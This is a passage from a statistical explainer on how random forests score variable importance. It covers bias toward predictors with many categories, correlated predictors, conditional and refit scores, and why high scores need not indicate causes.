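| cforest, subsamples | 37.0% | 72.9% | 94.3% | 99.4% |

With the weakest signal, randomForest did no better than picking one of the five predictors at random, which would be right 20% of the time. The meaningless predictors also made its predictions less accurate. With the strongest signal, where the lowest possible error rate is 30%, randomForest with bootstrap samples had an error rate of 40.3%, compared with 33.8% for cforest with subsamples.

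The effect was milder in real data. Strobl and colleagues reanalyzed a study of RNA editing, in which plant cells change certain letters of an RNA sequence from C to U. The data describe 876 sites in the mitochondria of thale cress, some edited and some not. The 43 predictors are the 40 neighboring letters, the site's position within its codon (a three-letter unit of the genetic code) and two numerical measures of folding energy. Michael Cummings and Daniel Myers had used impurity importance in the original analysis.

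The new permutation importances largely agreed with the original ranking, although cforest separated the relevant predictors from the rest more clearly. Error rates on held-out sites ranged from just 27.9% for cforest with subsamples to 29.0% for randomForest with bootstrap samples. The small difference isn't surprising, since 41 of the 43 predictors have four categories each and so offer the same number of cuts. The reanalysis therefore doesn't show that the bias had produced a false discovery. The simulations are much stronger evidence that it can, but they deliberately mixed predictor types.

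### Why bootstrap samples make it worse

Although cforest chooses predictors more fairly, its trees still split too often on predictors with many categories when they are grown on bootstrap samples. Strobl and colleagues traced this to drawing cases with replacement. They ran chi-squared tests, which measure how far the counts in a table depart from those expected under independence, on data where no predictor was related to the response. In the original samples, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. In bootstrap samples of the same data, they shifted toward zero, most of all for predictors with many categories.

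A bootstrap sample contains the chance patterns of the original data and adds new ones by leaving out some cases and repeating others. This roughly doubles the chi-squared statistic. For an irrelevant predictor with two categories, the average rises from 1 to about 2, which has a p-value of 0.16. With 20 categories, it rises from 19 to about 38, which has a p-value of 0.006. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the bootstrap sample grows along with the original. Subsampling removes the effect, because a subsample is a smaller sample from the same population.

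For randomForest, however, switching to subsamples made almost no difference, because the bias in choosing cuts was much larger.

### Repairs and their limits

Strobl and colleagues recommended conditional inference forests with subsamples. This removes the preference for predictors with many categories, but it is slower, taking 4.8 seconds on the RNA data compared with 0.2 for randomForest on subsamples. A meaningless predictor can still rank first in these forests when the signal is weak, as happened in 63% of the runs in the 45% / 55% simulation.

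Another approach is to keep the ordinary forest and calculate impurity importance using out-of-bag cases. Li and colleagues keep the contributions $f_j$ from the training cases and calculate their covariance with the out-of-bag responses, so a cut that reduced impurity by chance in training can lower the score as easily as raise it. Recalculating each drop in impurity on the out-of-bag cases wouldn't work, because dividing a group of cases in two can never raise the average impurity. The drops would still never be negative, so chance gains would still accumulate.

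Zhou and Hooker, in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, combine training and out-of-bag cases differently. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) shows that both methods belong to one family. Its formula mixes the impurity in the training cases with the impurity in the out-of-bag cases, and adds a penalty when the class shares differ between the two groups.

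Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, correct the score by estimating the bias and subtracting it. Before growing the forest, their algorithm shuffles the cases once to give every predictor a scrambled copy with the same values but no relation to the response. At each node, it draws candidates from the real and scrambled predictors. A split on a real predictor adds to that predictor's score, and a split on its scrambled copy subtracts from it. For a meaningless predictor, the additions and subtractions cancel on average.

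In simulations of meaningless predictors with 2 to 30 categories, the corrected impurity importance scores were centered on zero. The correction also fixes a related bias. Impurity importance favors predictors whose categories are more evenly filled, even when all the predictors have the same number of categories, a case in which Strobl and colleagues had considered rankings safe. In genetic studies, this bias gives common variants higher scores than rare ones when neither is related to the disease.

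Corrected impurity importance is also fast to compute. On data from 364 people with 380,157 genetic variants, growing the forest and computing the scores took 7 minutes for ordinary impurity importance, 9 minutes for the corrected version and 6 hours for permutation importance.

Nembrini and colleagues note that the corrected score of a meaningless predictor still varies more when the predictor has more possible cuts, so such a predictor can still rank high by chance in a single data set. They add that correlation between predictors can also distort the scores. Because some splits use scrambled values, the forest may predict less well, so they advise growing a separate forest for prediction.

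Li and colleagues compared these methods on two classification tasks. The first had 1,000 simulated cases and 50 predictors with between 2 and 51 values. Only five predictors, all with few values, were relevant. The second used 80 numerical measurements for each of 3,912 regions of the fruit fly genome. They generated the response from five of these measurements and shuffled the rest. The table shows the probability that a relevant predictor outranks an irrelevant one, so a random ranking would score 0.5.

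| Score | Simulated, leaves of 1+ | Simulated, leaves of 100+ | Fly, leaves of 1+ | Fly, leaves of 100+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Impurity recalculated out of bag | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Permutation | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Corrected impurity (Nembrini and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
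| Out-of-bag covariance (Li and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Zhou and Hooker | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

With fully grown trees, ordinary impurity importance ranked the simulated predictors in almost the reverse of the correct order. Permutation importance was close to useless, though it didn't reverse the order. Li and colleagues suggest that the forests predicted poorly because the signal was so weak, so shuffling a predictor could not reduce their accuracy much. Permutation importance improved when they made the signal stronger.

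The fly data with large leaves are an exception, with ordinary impurity importance (0.88) beating the corrected version (0.76). All of these predictors are numerical, so there was probably little bias to remove, and subtracting a second noisy quantity may have done more harm than good. The best score depends on the data. The people who ran this comparison also developed one of the two top methods.

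An irrelevant predictor can score well above zero even when all the predictors are of the same type. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 cases with two independent numerical predictors, only one of which determined the response. A forest of trees at most two splits deep had perfect accuracy but gave the irrelevant predictor 16% of the total importance, while a single decision tree gave it none. The forest probably split on the irrelevant predictor because the relevant one wasn't always among the randomly drawn candidates.

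### What the software returns by default

Many scientists use whichever score their software gives them. In scikit-learn, each trained forest has an attribute called `feature_importances_`, which *Feature importances with a forest of trees* describes as based on the mean decrease in impurity. The default settings in scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* also favor the bias, because they use bootstrap samples, set no limit on depth and allow leaves as small as one case. The release notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) list no change to how forests calculate importance. Scikit-learn provides permutation importance as a separate function, and its *Titanic* example applies it to held-out passengers as an alternative.

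The R package randomForest likewise returns only impurity importance unless the user asks for permutation importance. The newer R package ranger returns no importance scores by default. To get them, according to R Documentation's *Ranger*, users must choose between impurity importance, Nembrini and colleagues' corrected version and permutation importance. By default, ranger also draws bootstrap samples and treats unordered categories as ordered. A predictor with 20 categories then allows at most 19 cuts instead of 524,287, which reduces its advantage, but the trees can only group categories that happen to be next to each other in that order.

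## What happens to the ranking when predictors are correlated?

Correlation between predictors can raise or lower an importance score, even when every predictor is numerical and the software settings are sound. Several predictors that carry the same information may split the credit so thinly that each looks unimportant, which is called *dilution*. A predictor with no influence of its own may also receive credit that belongs to a correlated one, which is called *inflation*.

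### Dilution

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derived a formula for dilution. Suppose there are $p$ predictors with variance 1, every pair has correlation $c$, and each predictor has the same covariance $t$ with the response. If the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the best prediction is a weighted sum of the predictors, and by symmetry each gets the same weight $a$. A predictor's covariance with the response comes partly from its own weight and partly from the $p-1$ predictors correlated with it:

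$$t = a + (p-1)\,c\,a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{t}{1-c+pc}.$$

When contributions add up, permutation importance is twice the variance of the predictor's contribution:

$$\text{Perm}(X_j) = 2a^2 = 2\left(\frac{t}{1-c+pc}\right)^2.$$

The table applies this to predictors with $t = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$.

| Number of predictors | Importance of each | Sum of the scores | Variance they explain together |
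|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

Ten such predictors together explain slightly more of the response than one does, but each gets about an eightieth of the score that one would get alone, so their scores add up to only about an eighth of that score.

Weaker predictors can therefore outrank stronger ones. In one of Gregorutti and colleagues' examples, two predictors have a covariance of 0.7 with the response and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Four others have a covariance of 0.6 with the response but are independent. The formula gives the two strong predictors a score of 0.27 each and the four weaker ones 0.72 each. If you delete one of the strong pair, the other's score rises to 0.98 and it ranks first.

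Gregorutti and colleagues tested the formula on real forests, varying the correlation between two predictors from 0 to 1 and then the number of correlated predictors from 2 to 62. In both experiments, the average scores over 100 simulations largely followed the formula. Negative correlation raises the scores. With $c = -0.5$ and $t = 0.6$, two predictors would score 2.88 each, because they partly cancel each other and the model has to put large weights on both.

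Dilution is consistent with the earlier example in which $Y = X_1 + X_2$ and each predictor had a permutation importance of 2 at any correlation. The weights in that example were fixed at 1, so each predictor's covariance with the response grew as the correlation rose. The dilution formula fixes the covariance instead, so the weights have to shrink as the correlation rises.

### Inflation

In practice, correlation can raise a predictor's score above what its weight in the model justifies, although according to the formula it never should. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) simulated a response that is a weighted sum of twelve predictors plus a little noise. The first four predictors have pairwise correlations of 0.9, and the other eight are independent. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures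 under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) reused the model and calculated each predictor's correlation with the response. The last column of the table is twice the squared coefficient, which is the score a forest would give if it had learned the model perfectly.

| Predictor | Correlated group? | Coefficient | Correlation with response | Ideal permutation importance |
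|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, $X_2$ | yes | 5 | 0.82 | 50 |
| $X_3$ | yes | 2 | 0.80 | 8 |
| $X_4$ | yes | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| $X_5$, $X_6$ | no | −5 | −0.36 | 50 |
| $X_7$ | no | −2 | −0.15 | 8 |
| $X_8$ to $X_{12}$ | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strobl and colleagues grew conditional inference forests on 500 simulated data sets. The correlated predictors had much higher importance scores than independent ones with coefficients of the same size, and even $X_4$, whose coefficient was zero, was assigned some importance. The effect was strongest when the algorithm chose from only a few candidate predictors at each node.

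They identified two causes, the first of which is how trees grow. A tree's first split depends only on marginal association, and $X_4$ has a correlation of 0.78 with the response, while $X_5$, which has a real influence, has a correlation of only 0.36 in absolute value. Trees therefore often split on $X_4$ early, especially when $X_1$ and $X_2$ aren't among the candidates. The second cause is that shuffling a predictor breaks its relation to both the response and the other predictors. Accuracy can fall for either reason, and the importance score doesn't separate them.

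### Why two studies of the same model disagreed

Nicodemus and colleagues simulated 500 data sets of 2,000 cases and grew 5,000 trees on each, using both ordinary and conditional inference forests. They confirmed that when correlated predictors are associated with the response, trees tend to split first on them and their permutation importance is higher. With eight candidate predictors at each node, the importance scores matched the pattern of the coefficients more closely.

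But counting every cut in every tree gave a different pattern. In the 2008 study, the trees still used $X_3$ and $X_4$ more often than their independent counterparts $X_7$ and $X_8$. In the 2010 study, the trees used the independent predictors $X_5$ and $X_6$ slightly more often than $X_1$ and $X_2$ whenever there was more than one candidate for each cut, because the correlated predictors competed for the same cuts. Nicodemus and colleagues attribute the difference to settings that control tree depth. Most cuts in a shallow tree are early ones, where marginal association dominates. A deeper tree has many later cuts, made after a cut on $X_1$ or $X_2$ has already captured most of the group's shared information.

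In their simulations, correlation did not inflate importance when no predictor was related to the response. The median scores of correlated and independent predictors then differed by less than about 0.014. Correlation raises an irrelevant predictor's importance only when that predictor is correlated with a relevant one. The exception was a scaled version of the score, which divides permutation importance by its standard error and favored correlated predictors even when none was related to the response.

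The two groups also disagreed about whether to call inflation a bias. Nicodemus and colleagues point out that in a genetic study, markers close together on a chromosome tend to be correlated, so high scores for the neighbors of a causal variant may help researchers find the right region. The same scores would mislead someone trying to identify the causal variant itself.

### Impossible cases

A forest's score for $X_4$ would be zero if the forest had learned that $X_4$ has no effect. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) explains why the forest doesn't learn this everywhere. If a data set records sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy status creates pregnant men, and the score then depends on *extrapolation*, because the forest has to make predictions outside the range of its training data.

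Their simplest example has two predictors between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.9. The response is $X_1$ plus a little noise, and $X_2$ has no effect. The 200 training cases lie near the diagonal of a square, where both predictors are low or both are high. Shuffling $X_2$ scatters the cases over the whole square, including the corner where $X_1$ is high and $X_2$ is low.

The right prediction in that corner is high, because only $X_1$ matters. However, the corner contains almost no training cases, so any leaf that covers it must take its cases from elsewhere. In some trees the leaf extends from the region where both predictors are high, and the prediction is about right. In others it extends from the region where both are low, and the prediction is far too low. The forest averages these trees, so its prediction depends on $X_2$ in this corner, though it hardly does near the diagonal. Shuffling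 $X_2$ therefore makes the predictions worse, and $X_2$ gets a positive score.

Hooker and Mentch then tested ten predictors on 2,000 cases. $X_1$ to $X_5$ all had a coefficient of 1, and only $X_1$ and $X_2$ were correlated, again at 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked these two above $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, and often above $X_9$, which had a coefficient of 1.2. A linear regression on the same data ranked all the predictors correctly. When the predictors were independent, all three methods agreed. The misranking therefore requires both correlated predictors and a flexible model.

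More data helps only to some extent. In a variant where $X_1$ and $X_2$ had smaller coefficients than $X_3$ to $X_5$, large samples corrected the ranking when the correlation was weak, but $X_1$ and $X_2$ still ranked too high with 5,000 cases when the correlation was strong.

### Conditional permutation and refit importance

Shuffling a predictor only among similar cases is one way to avoid creating impossible ones. Strobl and colleagues illustrate this with a study of hospitals. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also had higher death rates, but the association disappeared when researchers compared hospitals whose patients were equally ill. A conditional shuffle would exchange complication rates only between hospitals with equally ill patients, while an ordinary shuffle would exchange them between any two hospitals.

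*Conditional permutation importance* replaces a predictor's value with one drawn from its distribution among cases that match on all the other predictors. If $m$ is the trained model, $L$ the error measure and $X^{*}$ the case with its new value of $X_j$, then

$$\text{Cond}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, m(X^{*}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, m(X))\big].$$

*Refit importance* avoids altered cases altogether by training a second model, $m_{-j}$, without the predictor:

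$$\text{Refit}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, m_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, m(X))\big].$$

With squared error and models that predict as well as possible, conditional permutation importance is exactly twice refit importance. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defines the conditional score with a factor of ½, which makes the two equal.

Cases in real data rarely match exactly on many numerical predictors, so every method has to approximate the conditional shuffle. Strobl and colleagues take a tree's cut points on the correlated predictors, extend each cut across the whole data set to form a grid, and shuffle $X_j$ only within the grid's cells. Another method predicts $X_j$ from the other predictors, shuffles the prediction errors among cases, and adds them back to the predictions.

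In the twelve-predictor model, the grid method gave $X_1$ and $X_2$ almost the same importance as $X_5$ and $X_6$. It lowered the scores of $X_3$ and $X_4$, though they remained somewhat too high. Strobl and colleagues considered this a success because the scores matched the coefficients better. But Nicodemus and colleagues found that with three or eight candidate predictors per node, the conditional scores of $X_5$ and $X_6$ rose above those of $X_1$ and $X_2$.

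The second result is closer to what the score should be. Hooker and Mentch proved that, for a linear model, a predictor's conditional permutation importance equals twice its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other predictors leave unexplained. The rest of the correlated group leaves only 13% of the variance of $X_1$ unexplained, so its ideal conditional score is 6.6, compared with 50 for $X_5$. It is also lower than the 8 of $X_7$, whose coefficient is less than half as large. The close match to the coefficients in 2008 therefore probably came from coarse grid cells, within which permuting $X_1$ could still weaken its correlation with the group. The larger trees of 2010 have more cut points and therefore smaller cells.

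Conditional scores remove inflation but make dilution worse. In the dilution example, a predictor's conditional score falls from 0.72 when it is alone to 0.04 when there are two such predictors and 0.001 when there are ten. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) also warns that conditional permutation can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated predictors.

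The changes are smaller in real data. Strobl and colleagues compared the two kinds of shuffle on 310 short protein fragments, using 104 chemical properties to predict whether each fragment binds to a target. The leading predictors stood out with both shuffles. Lower in the ranking, polarity at the third position rose from 11th to 7th place, overtaking two properties that were correlated with influential ones. The true order is unknown, so this comparison shows only that the choice of shuffle affects the ranking.

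Both scores also take more computing. Refit importance requires a new forest for each predictor, and Nicodemus and colleagues could calculate the conditional scores on only 500 of their 2,000 cases.

### What each score can reveal

Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, worked out what a scientist may conclude about associations from a nonzero score. Their results apply to exact scores, so a real analysis also needs a statistical test and data the model hasn't seen.

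| Score | What a nonzero value shows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Marginal association | Among cases with the same response, the predictor is independent of the others |
| Model with the predictor alone, compared with no predictors | Marginal association | Both models predict as well as possible |
| Conditional permutation | Association given all the others | The new values follow the true conditional distribution |
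| Refit | Association given all the others | Both models predict as well as possible |

The condition for permutation importance rarely holds. Ewald and colleagues prove that the score can be misleading without it. In their example, a response $Y$ and a predictor $X_1$ are independent and each have variance 1, and a second predictor, $X_2$, is an exact copy of $X_1$. The model predicts $X_1 - X_2$, which is always 0 in real data, so its mean squared error is 1, the lowest any model could achieve. Shuffling $X_1$ makes the prediction a difference between two independent values, which has a variance of 2. The error rises to 3, so $X_1$ has a permutation importance of 2 although it carries no information about the response.

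Forests seem less prone to this failure than regression models. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, Ewald and colleagues included two nearly identical predictors that had nothing to do with the response. A linear model with interactions learned weights of 0.36 and −0.36 for them, which cancel in the unpermuted data. Permutation importance then marked both predictors as relevant for the linear model, but not for the forest.

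The same simulation shows how little a conditional score can reveal about a predictor with a close copy. The response was $X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5$ plus noise, and $X_4$ was $X_3$ plus a small random amount. Ewald and colleagues report that the conditional and refit scores picked out only $X_5$, and they describe this as correct, although $X_4$ and $X_5$ have the same role in the equation. Because $X_3$ can replace $X_4$ almost perfectly, the exact refit importance of $X_4$ is 0.02, which is easy to mistake for zero because it is only 1% of the maximum, 2.01 for $X_5$.

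A score of exactly zero also doesn't always mean that a predictor is unrelated to the response. If the model minimizes squared error, all of these scores, like variance-based impurity importance, can miss a predictor that affects only the spread of the response. Ewald and colleagues show that a zero refit or conditional score rules out a conditional association if the model predicts probabilities as well as possible and the error measure is cross-entropy, which penalizes wrong probabilities. For a zero permutation score to rule out a marginal association, the predictors must also be independent of each other.

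As a practical example, Hooker and Mentch trained a forest to predict daily bike rentals from 12 predictors, using 731 days of data. It explained 90% of the variance on test days. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 were in the top six by both permutation and refit importance, but in different orders. The disagreement was larger in the hourly data, where temperature ranked high by permutation importance but low when they shuffled it and then trained a new forest. The data also contain a "feels-like" temperature, which probably explains why the new forest predicted almost as well without the original.

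Neither ranking of temperature is wrong. The first forest did rely on temperature, and a different forest could do without it.

### Many equally good models

Scornet's ideal trees showed that equally good models can rank correlated predictors in opposite orders. When predictors are redundant, there can be infinitely many such models. Suppose $Y = X_1$ plus noise, $X_1$ has variance 1, and $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$. Then the model $wX_1 + (1-w)X_2$ gives the same predictions for every $w$, but the permutation importance is $2w^2$ for $X_1$ and $2(1-w)^2$ for $X_2$.

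| Weight on $X_1$ | Importance of $X_1$ | Importance of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

A scientist cannot choose between these rankings by testing accuracy. When predictors are near copies, the differences in accuracy are too small to distinguish from noise in a limited sample, which is one reason lists of important genes vary so much between studies. Ascites and albumin in Breiman's hepatitis data were a mild case of this problem.

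Growing more trees doesn't solve the problem. Strobl and colleagues advise using enough trees that forests with different random seeds give the same ranking, but this only shows that the ranking is stable for one method and one data set. Other models may be just as accurate while relying on different predictors.

Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici therefore proposed scoring a predictor across the whole *Rashomon set*, which contains every model of a given type with close to the best accuracy. As Ewald and colleagues describe it, the method calculates the predictor's importance in each of these models and reports the range. In the example above, if $w$ must lie between 0 and 1, both predictors have a range of 0 to 2. The lower limit of 0 shows that a good model can leave out either one if it keeps the other. An independent predictor with a coefficient of 1 would score 2 in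 every equally good model, so its range would show that no good model can leave it out.

A range depends on its extremes, which may come from unusual models. The *Rashomon importance distribution*, by Jon Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, instead reports how the scores are distributed across the set and adds confidence intervals. Both proposals depend on the type of model and on how much accuracy a model may lose and still count as good. Neither identifies which of the good models resembles nature. Ewald and colleagues say the approach rests on the hope that some of them do.

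### Remedies and diagnostics since 2025

Newer methods mostly try to make conditional shuffling more accurate or to warn users when they need it. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) found that shuffling prediction errors can still create cases outside the range of the data. Their algorithm converts each predictor to a normal distribution by matching ranks, shuffles the errors, and converts the values back. They proved that the new cases follow the original distribution if the converted predictors are jointly normal.

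They tested it on Hooker and Mentch's ten predictors. At a correlation of 0.9, the true conditional importance of $X_1$ and $X_2$ falls from 0.167 to 0.033. The new scores almost matched the true values for linear models and neural networks. They varied more for forests, which also predicted less well, explaining 85% of the variance compared with 99%. Changing how predictors are shuffled can't correct for a forest's failure to learn the relationship.

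A second test suggests that extrapolation may do less damage in forests than in other models. In a linear regression with interactions, fitted to house prices in 506 districts of Boston, the share of land zoned for large lots had an importance of about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices. With the restricted shuffle, the score dropped to 0.72. The forest's scores changed much less. A forest's predictions are averages of responses in its training data, so they can't leave the observed range, whereas a regression's predictions can. But in the ten-predictor test, ordinary shuffling inflated the correlated pair's scores more in the forest than in the other models.

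Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a test for users who want to calculate conditional scores only when necessary. It measures the average distance from each shuffled case to the training cases in the same leaves, and compares this with the distance after shuffling an added column of random numbers. If shuffling a predictor produces a much larger distance than shuffling the random column, the forest is extrapolating. In simulations with eight predictors and 500 cases, two predictors with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values of at most 0.0002, while the median p-value for independent predictors was above 0.5.

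The test becomes unreliable with many predictors, because distances between cases then become too similar. In simulations with 50 to 150 cases and up to 250 predictors, it gradually lost the ability to detect correlated predictors. Genetic data have thousands of predictors, so Foote and Krizanc suggest combining them into a few groups first. They also treat the conditional score as the truth. In one simulation, all eight predictors had the same coefficient, but ordinary permutation importance ranked the two independent predictors last and the conditional score ranked them first. A scientist therefore couldn't use either ranking to compare the coefficients.

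Scores based on *accumulated local effects* come closer to the coefficients in some cases. Computing them involves moving a predictor only a short distance from its actual value, so the altered cases stay near real ones. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two such scores on the ten predictors. One was far from the true conditional values. The other, which measures how steeply the prediction changes, gave the correlated pair the same importance as the independent predictors with equal coefficients. That result is wrong if the score is meant to measure unique information, but it is what Verdinelli and Wasserman want from an importance score.

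In *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a correction for dilution. To score a predictor, they remove the other predictors that are correlated with it among cases with the same response, then measure how much accuracy it adds to the rest. In data on liver patients, this raised the scores of alkaline phosphatase and total protein from almost zero to clearly positive. Zhou and colleagues argue that the new scores make more sense because doctors consider these measurements important. But the data sets they used have no known true ranking, and a measurement can matter in medicine without making a particular model more accurate.

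Their correction also brings back the problem that conditional scores solve. In the twelve-predictor model, it would remove $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ before scoring $X_4$. $X_4$ would then appear to explain about 60% of the variance, even though its coefficient is zero. The corrected score is close to a marginal one and is useful for the same purposes.

It is often safer to score nearly interchangeable predictors as a group. The most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know is to remove or shuffle correlated predictors together and then train a new model. In the dilution example, removing one of the ten predictors barely reduces explained variance, while removing all ten reduces it by 0.40. The group score shows that the information matters, but not which member supplies it. To find that out, a researcher needs data in which the members vary separately, and an experiment may be the only way to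 get such data.

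## When does a high score mean that a variable is a cause?

A variable can predict a response well because it causes the response, because the response causes it, or because both depend on something else. For example, persistent coughing helps to predict lung cancer, but suppressing the cough doesn't prevent the cancer. Importance scores alone can't distinguish these cases, because a forest learns only from how the observed values vary together. Whether a high score indicates a cause depends on how the variables influence one another and which of them the scientist measured.

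### Causal graphs

A *causal graph* represents each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. An arrow from smoking to lung cancer means smoking is a *direct cause*, so changing it would change the risk of cancer even if you held every other variable in the graph fixed. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph also includes DNA damage in the lung, and smoking causes cancer only through that damage, the damage is a *mediator* and smoking is an indirect cause. A *confounder* is a cause of two variables, as smoking is of lung cancer and stained fingers. A *common effect*, or collider, has at least two causes. Coughing is a common effect of lung cancer and allergies.

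Holding a variable fixed can remove or create an association between two others, depending on whether it is a confounder, a mediator or a common effect. Holding a confounder fixed removes the association it produces, so stained fingers are associated with lung cancer in the whole population but not among people who smoke equally. Holding a mediator fixed also removes the association between a cause and its effect if the mediator is the only route between them. Holding a common effect fixed can create an association. Allergies and lung cancer may be unrelated in the population, but among people who cough, those without an allergy are more likely to have cancer, because something else must explain their cough.

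### Why the best predictors include effects

The same rules determine the Markov boundary, the smallest set of predictors that makes all the others uninformative about the response. *Causality-based Feature Selection* (2019) restates Judea Pearl's theorem that the boundary consists of the response's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In a lung cancer example from *Using Markov Boundary Approach for Interpretable and Generalizable Feature Selection* (2023), the boundary contains smoking and genetics as causes, coughing and fatigue as effects, and allergy as another cause of one of those effects.

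A perfect method for choosing predictors would return all five variables without identifying smoking and genetics as the causes. It would also leave out anything that affects lung cancer only through smoking, such as the price of cigarettes.

Allergy belongs in the set because it helps to interpret the cough. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a similar case, in which carbohydrate intake is uninformative alone but gains importance alongside a glucose value. A high glucose reading after a large meal is weaker evidence of diabetes than the same reading after a fast. Carbohydrate intake therefore improves the prediction even if it does not affect who has diabetes.

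The theorem assumes *causal sufficiency* and *faithfulness*. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) defines causal sufficiency as having measured every common cause of two or more of the variables. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data follows from the graph, which rules out effects that happen to cancel exactly. Exact copies of a variable also break faithfulness, and the boundary may then not be unique. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) shows that a predictor still belongs to every possible boundary if it has information about the outcome that all the others combined lack.

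### An effect that outranks the causes

A small example shows how far importance and causal effect can diverge. Let $X_1$ have variance 1, and let

$$X_2 = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_3 = Y + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 1 in the first two equations and 0.25 in the last. The graph is a chain, $X_1 \to X_2 \to Y \to X_3$. You could think of an exposure, the tissue damage it causes, a disease and a blood marker that the disease releases.

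$X_2$ differs from $Y$ by an error of variance 1 and $X_3$ by an error of variance 0.25, so the best prediction trusts $X_3$ four times as much:

$$0.2\,X_2 + 0.8\,X_3.$$

For a weighted sum, a predictor's permutation importance is twice its squared weight times its variance. $X_2$ has variance 2 and $X_3$ has variance 3.25, so their importances are $2 \times 0.2^2 \times 2 = 0.16$ and $2 \times 0.8^2 \times 3.25 = 4.16$. The table compares these scores with those from smaller models and with the true effects.

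| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, all three in the model | 0 | 0.16 | 4.16 |
| Importance, only $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the model | 0 | 4 | |
| Importance, only $X_1$ in the model | 2 | | |
| Change in $Y$ from raising the variable by one unit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

$X_3$, which has no effect on $Y$, scores 26 times as high as the direct cause, $X_2$. Intervening on $X_1$ is just as effective as intervening on $X_2$, but $X_1$ scores zero whenever the model includes $X_2$. Conditional permutation importance doesn't help, because it ranks the variables in the same order, with scores of 1.6 for $X_3$, 0.04 for $X_2$ and 0 for $X_1$.

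A real forest would not reproduce these numbers. $X_1$ has a correlation of 0.58 with $Y$, so some trees would split on it when the random draw excluded $X_2$ and $X_3$, and its score would rise above zero. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports that theoretical and simulated scores for correlated predictors agreed almost perfectly for a linear model, with notably weaker agreement for forests. $X_3$ would very probably still rank first, because it has the strongest association with $Y$ both alone and given the others.

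### Nine variables and a real forest

*Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) simulated 10,000 cases from a larger graph and trained forests on 6,000 of them. Apart from noise, $X = C - 2A$, $D = -2X$, $K = A$ and $Y = 2K - D$, while $F = 3X$, $G = D$ and $H = Y/2$. The effects in the table follow from these equations, and the correlations come from the paper.

| Variable | Role | Effect of one unit on $Y$ | Correlation with $Y$ |
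|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ | direct cause | 2 | −0.59 |
| $D$ | direct cause | −1 | −0.94 |
| $X$ | cause through $D$ | 2 | 0.92 |
| $C$ | cause through $X$ | 2 | 0.76 |
| $A$ | cause through $K$ and $X$ | −2 | −0.60 |
| $F$ | effect of $X$ | 0 | 0.91 |
| $G$ | effect of $D$ | 0 | −0.93 |
| $H$ | effect of $Y$ | 0 | 1.00 |

A correlation can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. Raising $K$ raises $Y$, but the two are negatively correlated because $A$ raises $K$ and also lowers $Y$ through a path that bypasses $K$.

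The Markov boundary is $K$, $D$ and $H$, and a linear regression gave clearly nonzero weights to exactly these three. A forest with scikit-learn's default settings gave almost all the importance to $H$, even though $K$ and $D$ together predict $Y$ as accurately as $H$ does, with an error standard deviation of 0.2. A tree can capture $H$ by splitting on one variable, but it needs many splits on both $K$ and $D$ to approximate their combination. By default, scikit-learn's regression forests search every predictor at every node, so $H$ masks the other two.

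Removing $H$ did not make the forest's ranking match the graph. The boundary is then $K$ and $D$, but the forest gave most importance to $C$ and $D$. The forest can use $C$ in place of $K$ because the two are closely correlated among cases with the same $D$. When Vowels removed $D$ too, the impurity importance went almost entirely to $G$, which has no effect on $Y$.

For exploratory research, Vowels recommends measuring each variable's mutual information with the response, or using *causal discovery* algorithms, which infer causal arrows from patterns of conditional independence. Mutual information would have flagged all eight variables, but only as associated with the response. Causal discovery can identify a common effect, because its causes become associated when you hold the effect fixed. It can't distinguish $A \to B \to C$ from $A \leftarrow B \to C$ by independence tests alone, so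 it often leaves some arrows without a direction.

### Hidden causes and selected cases

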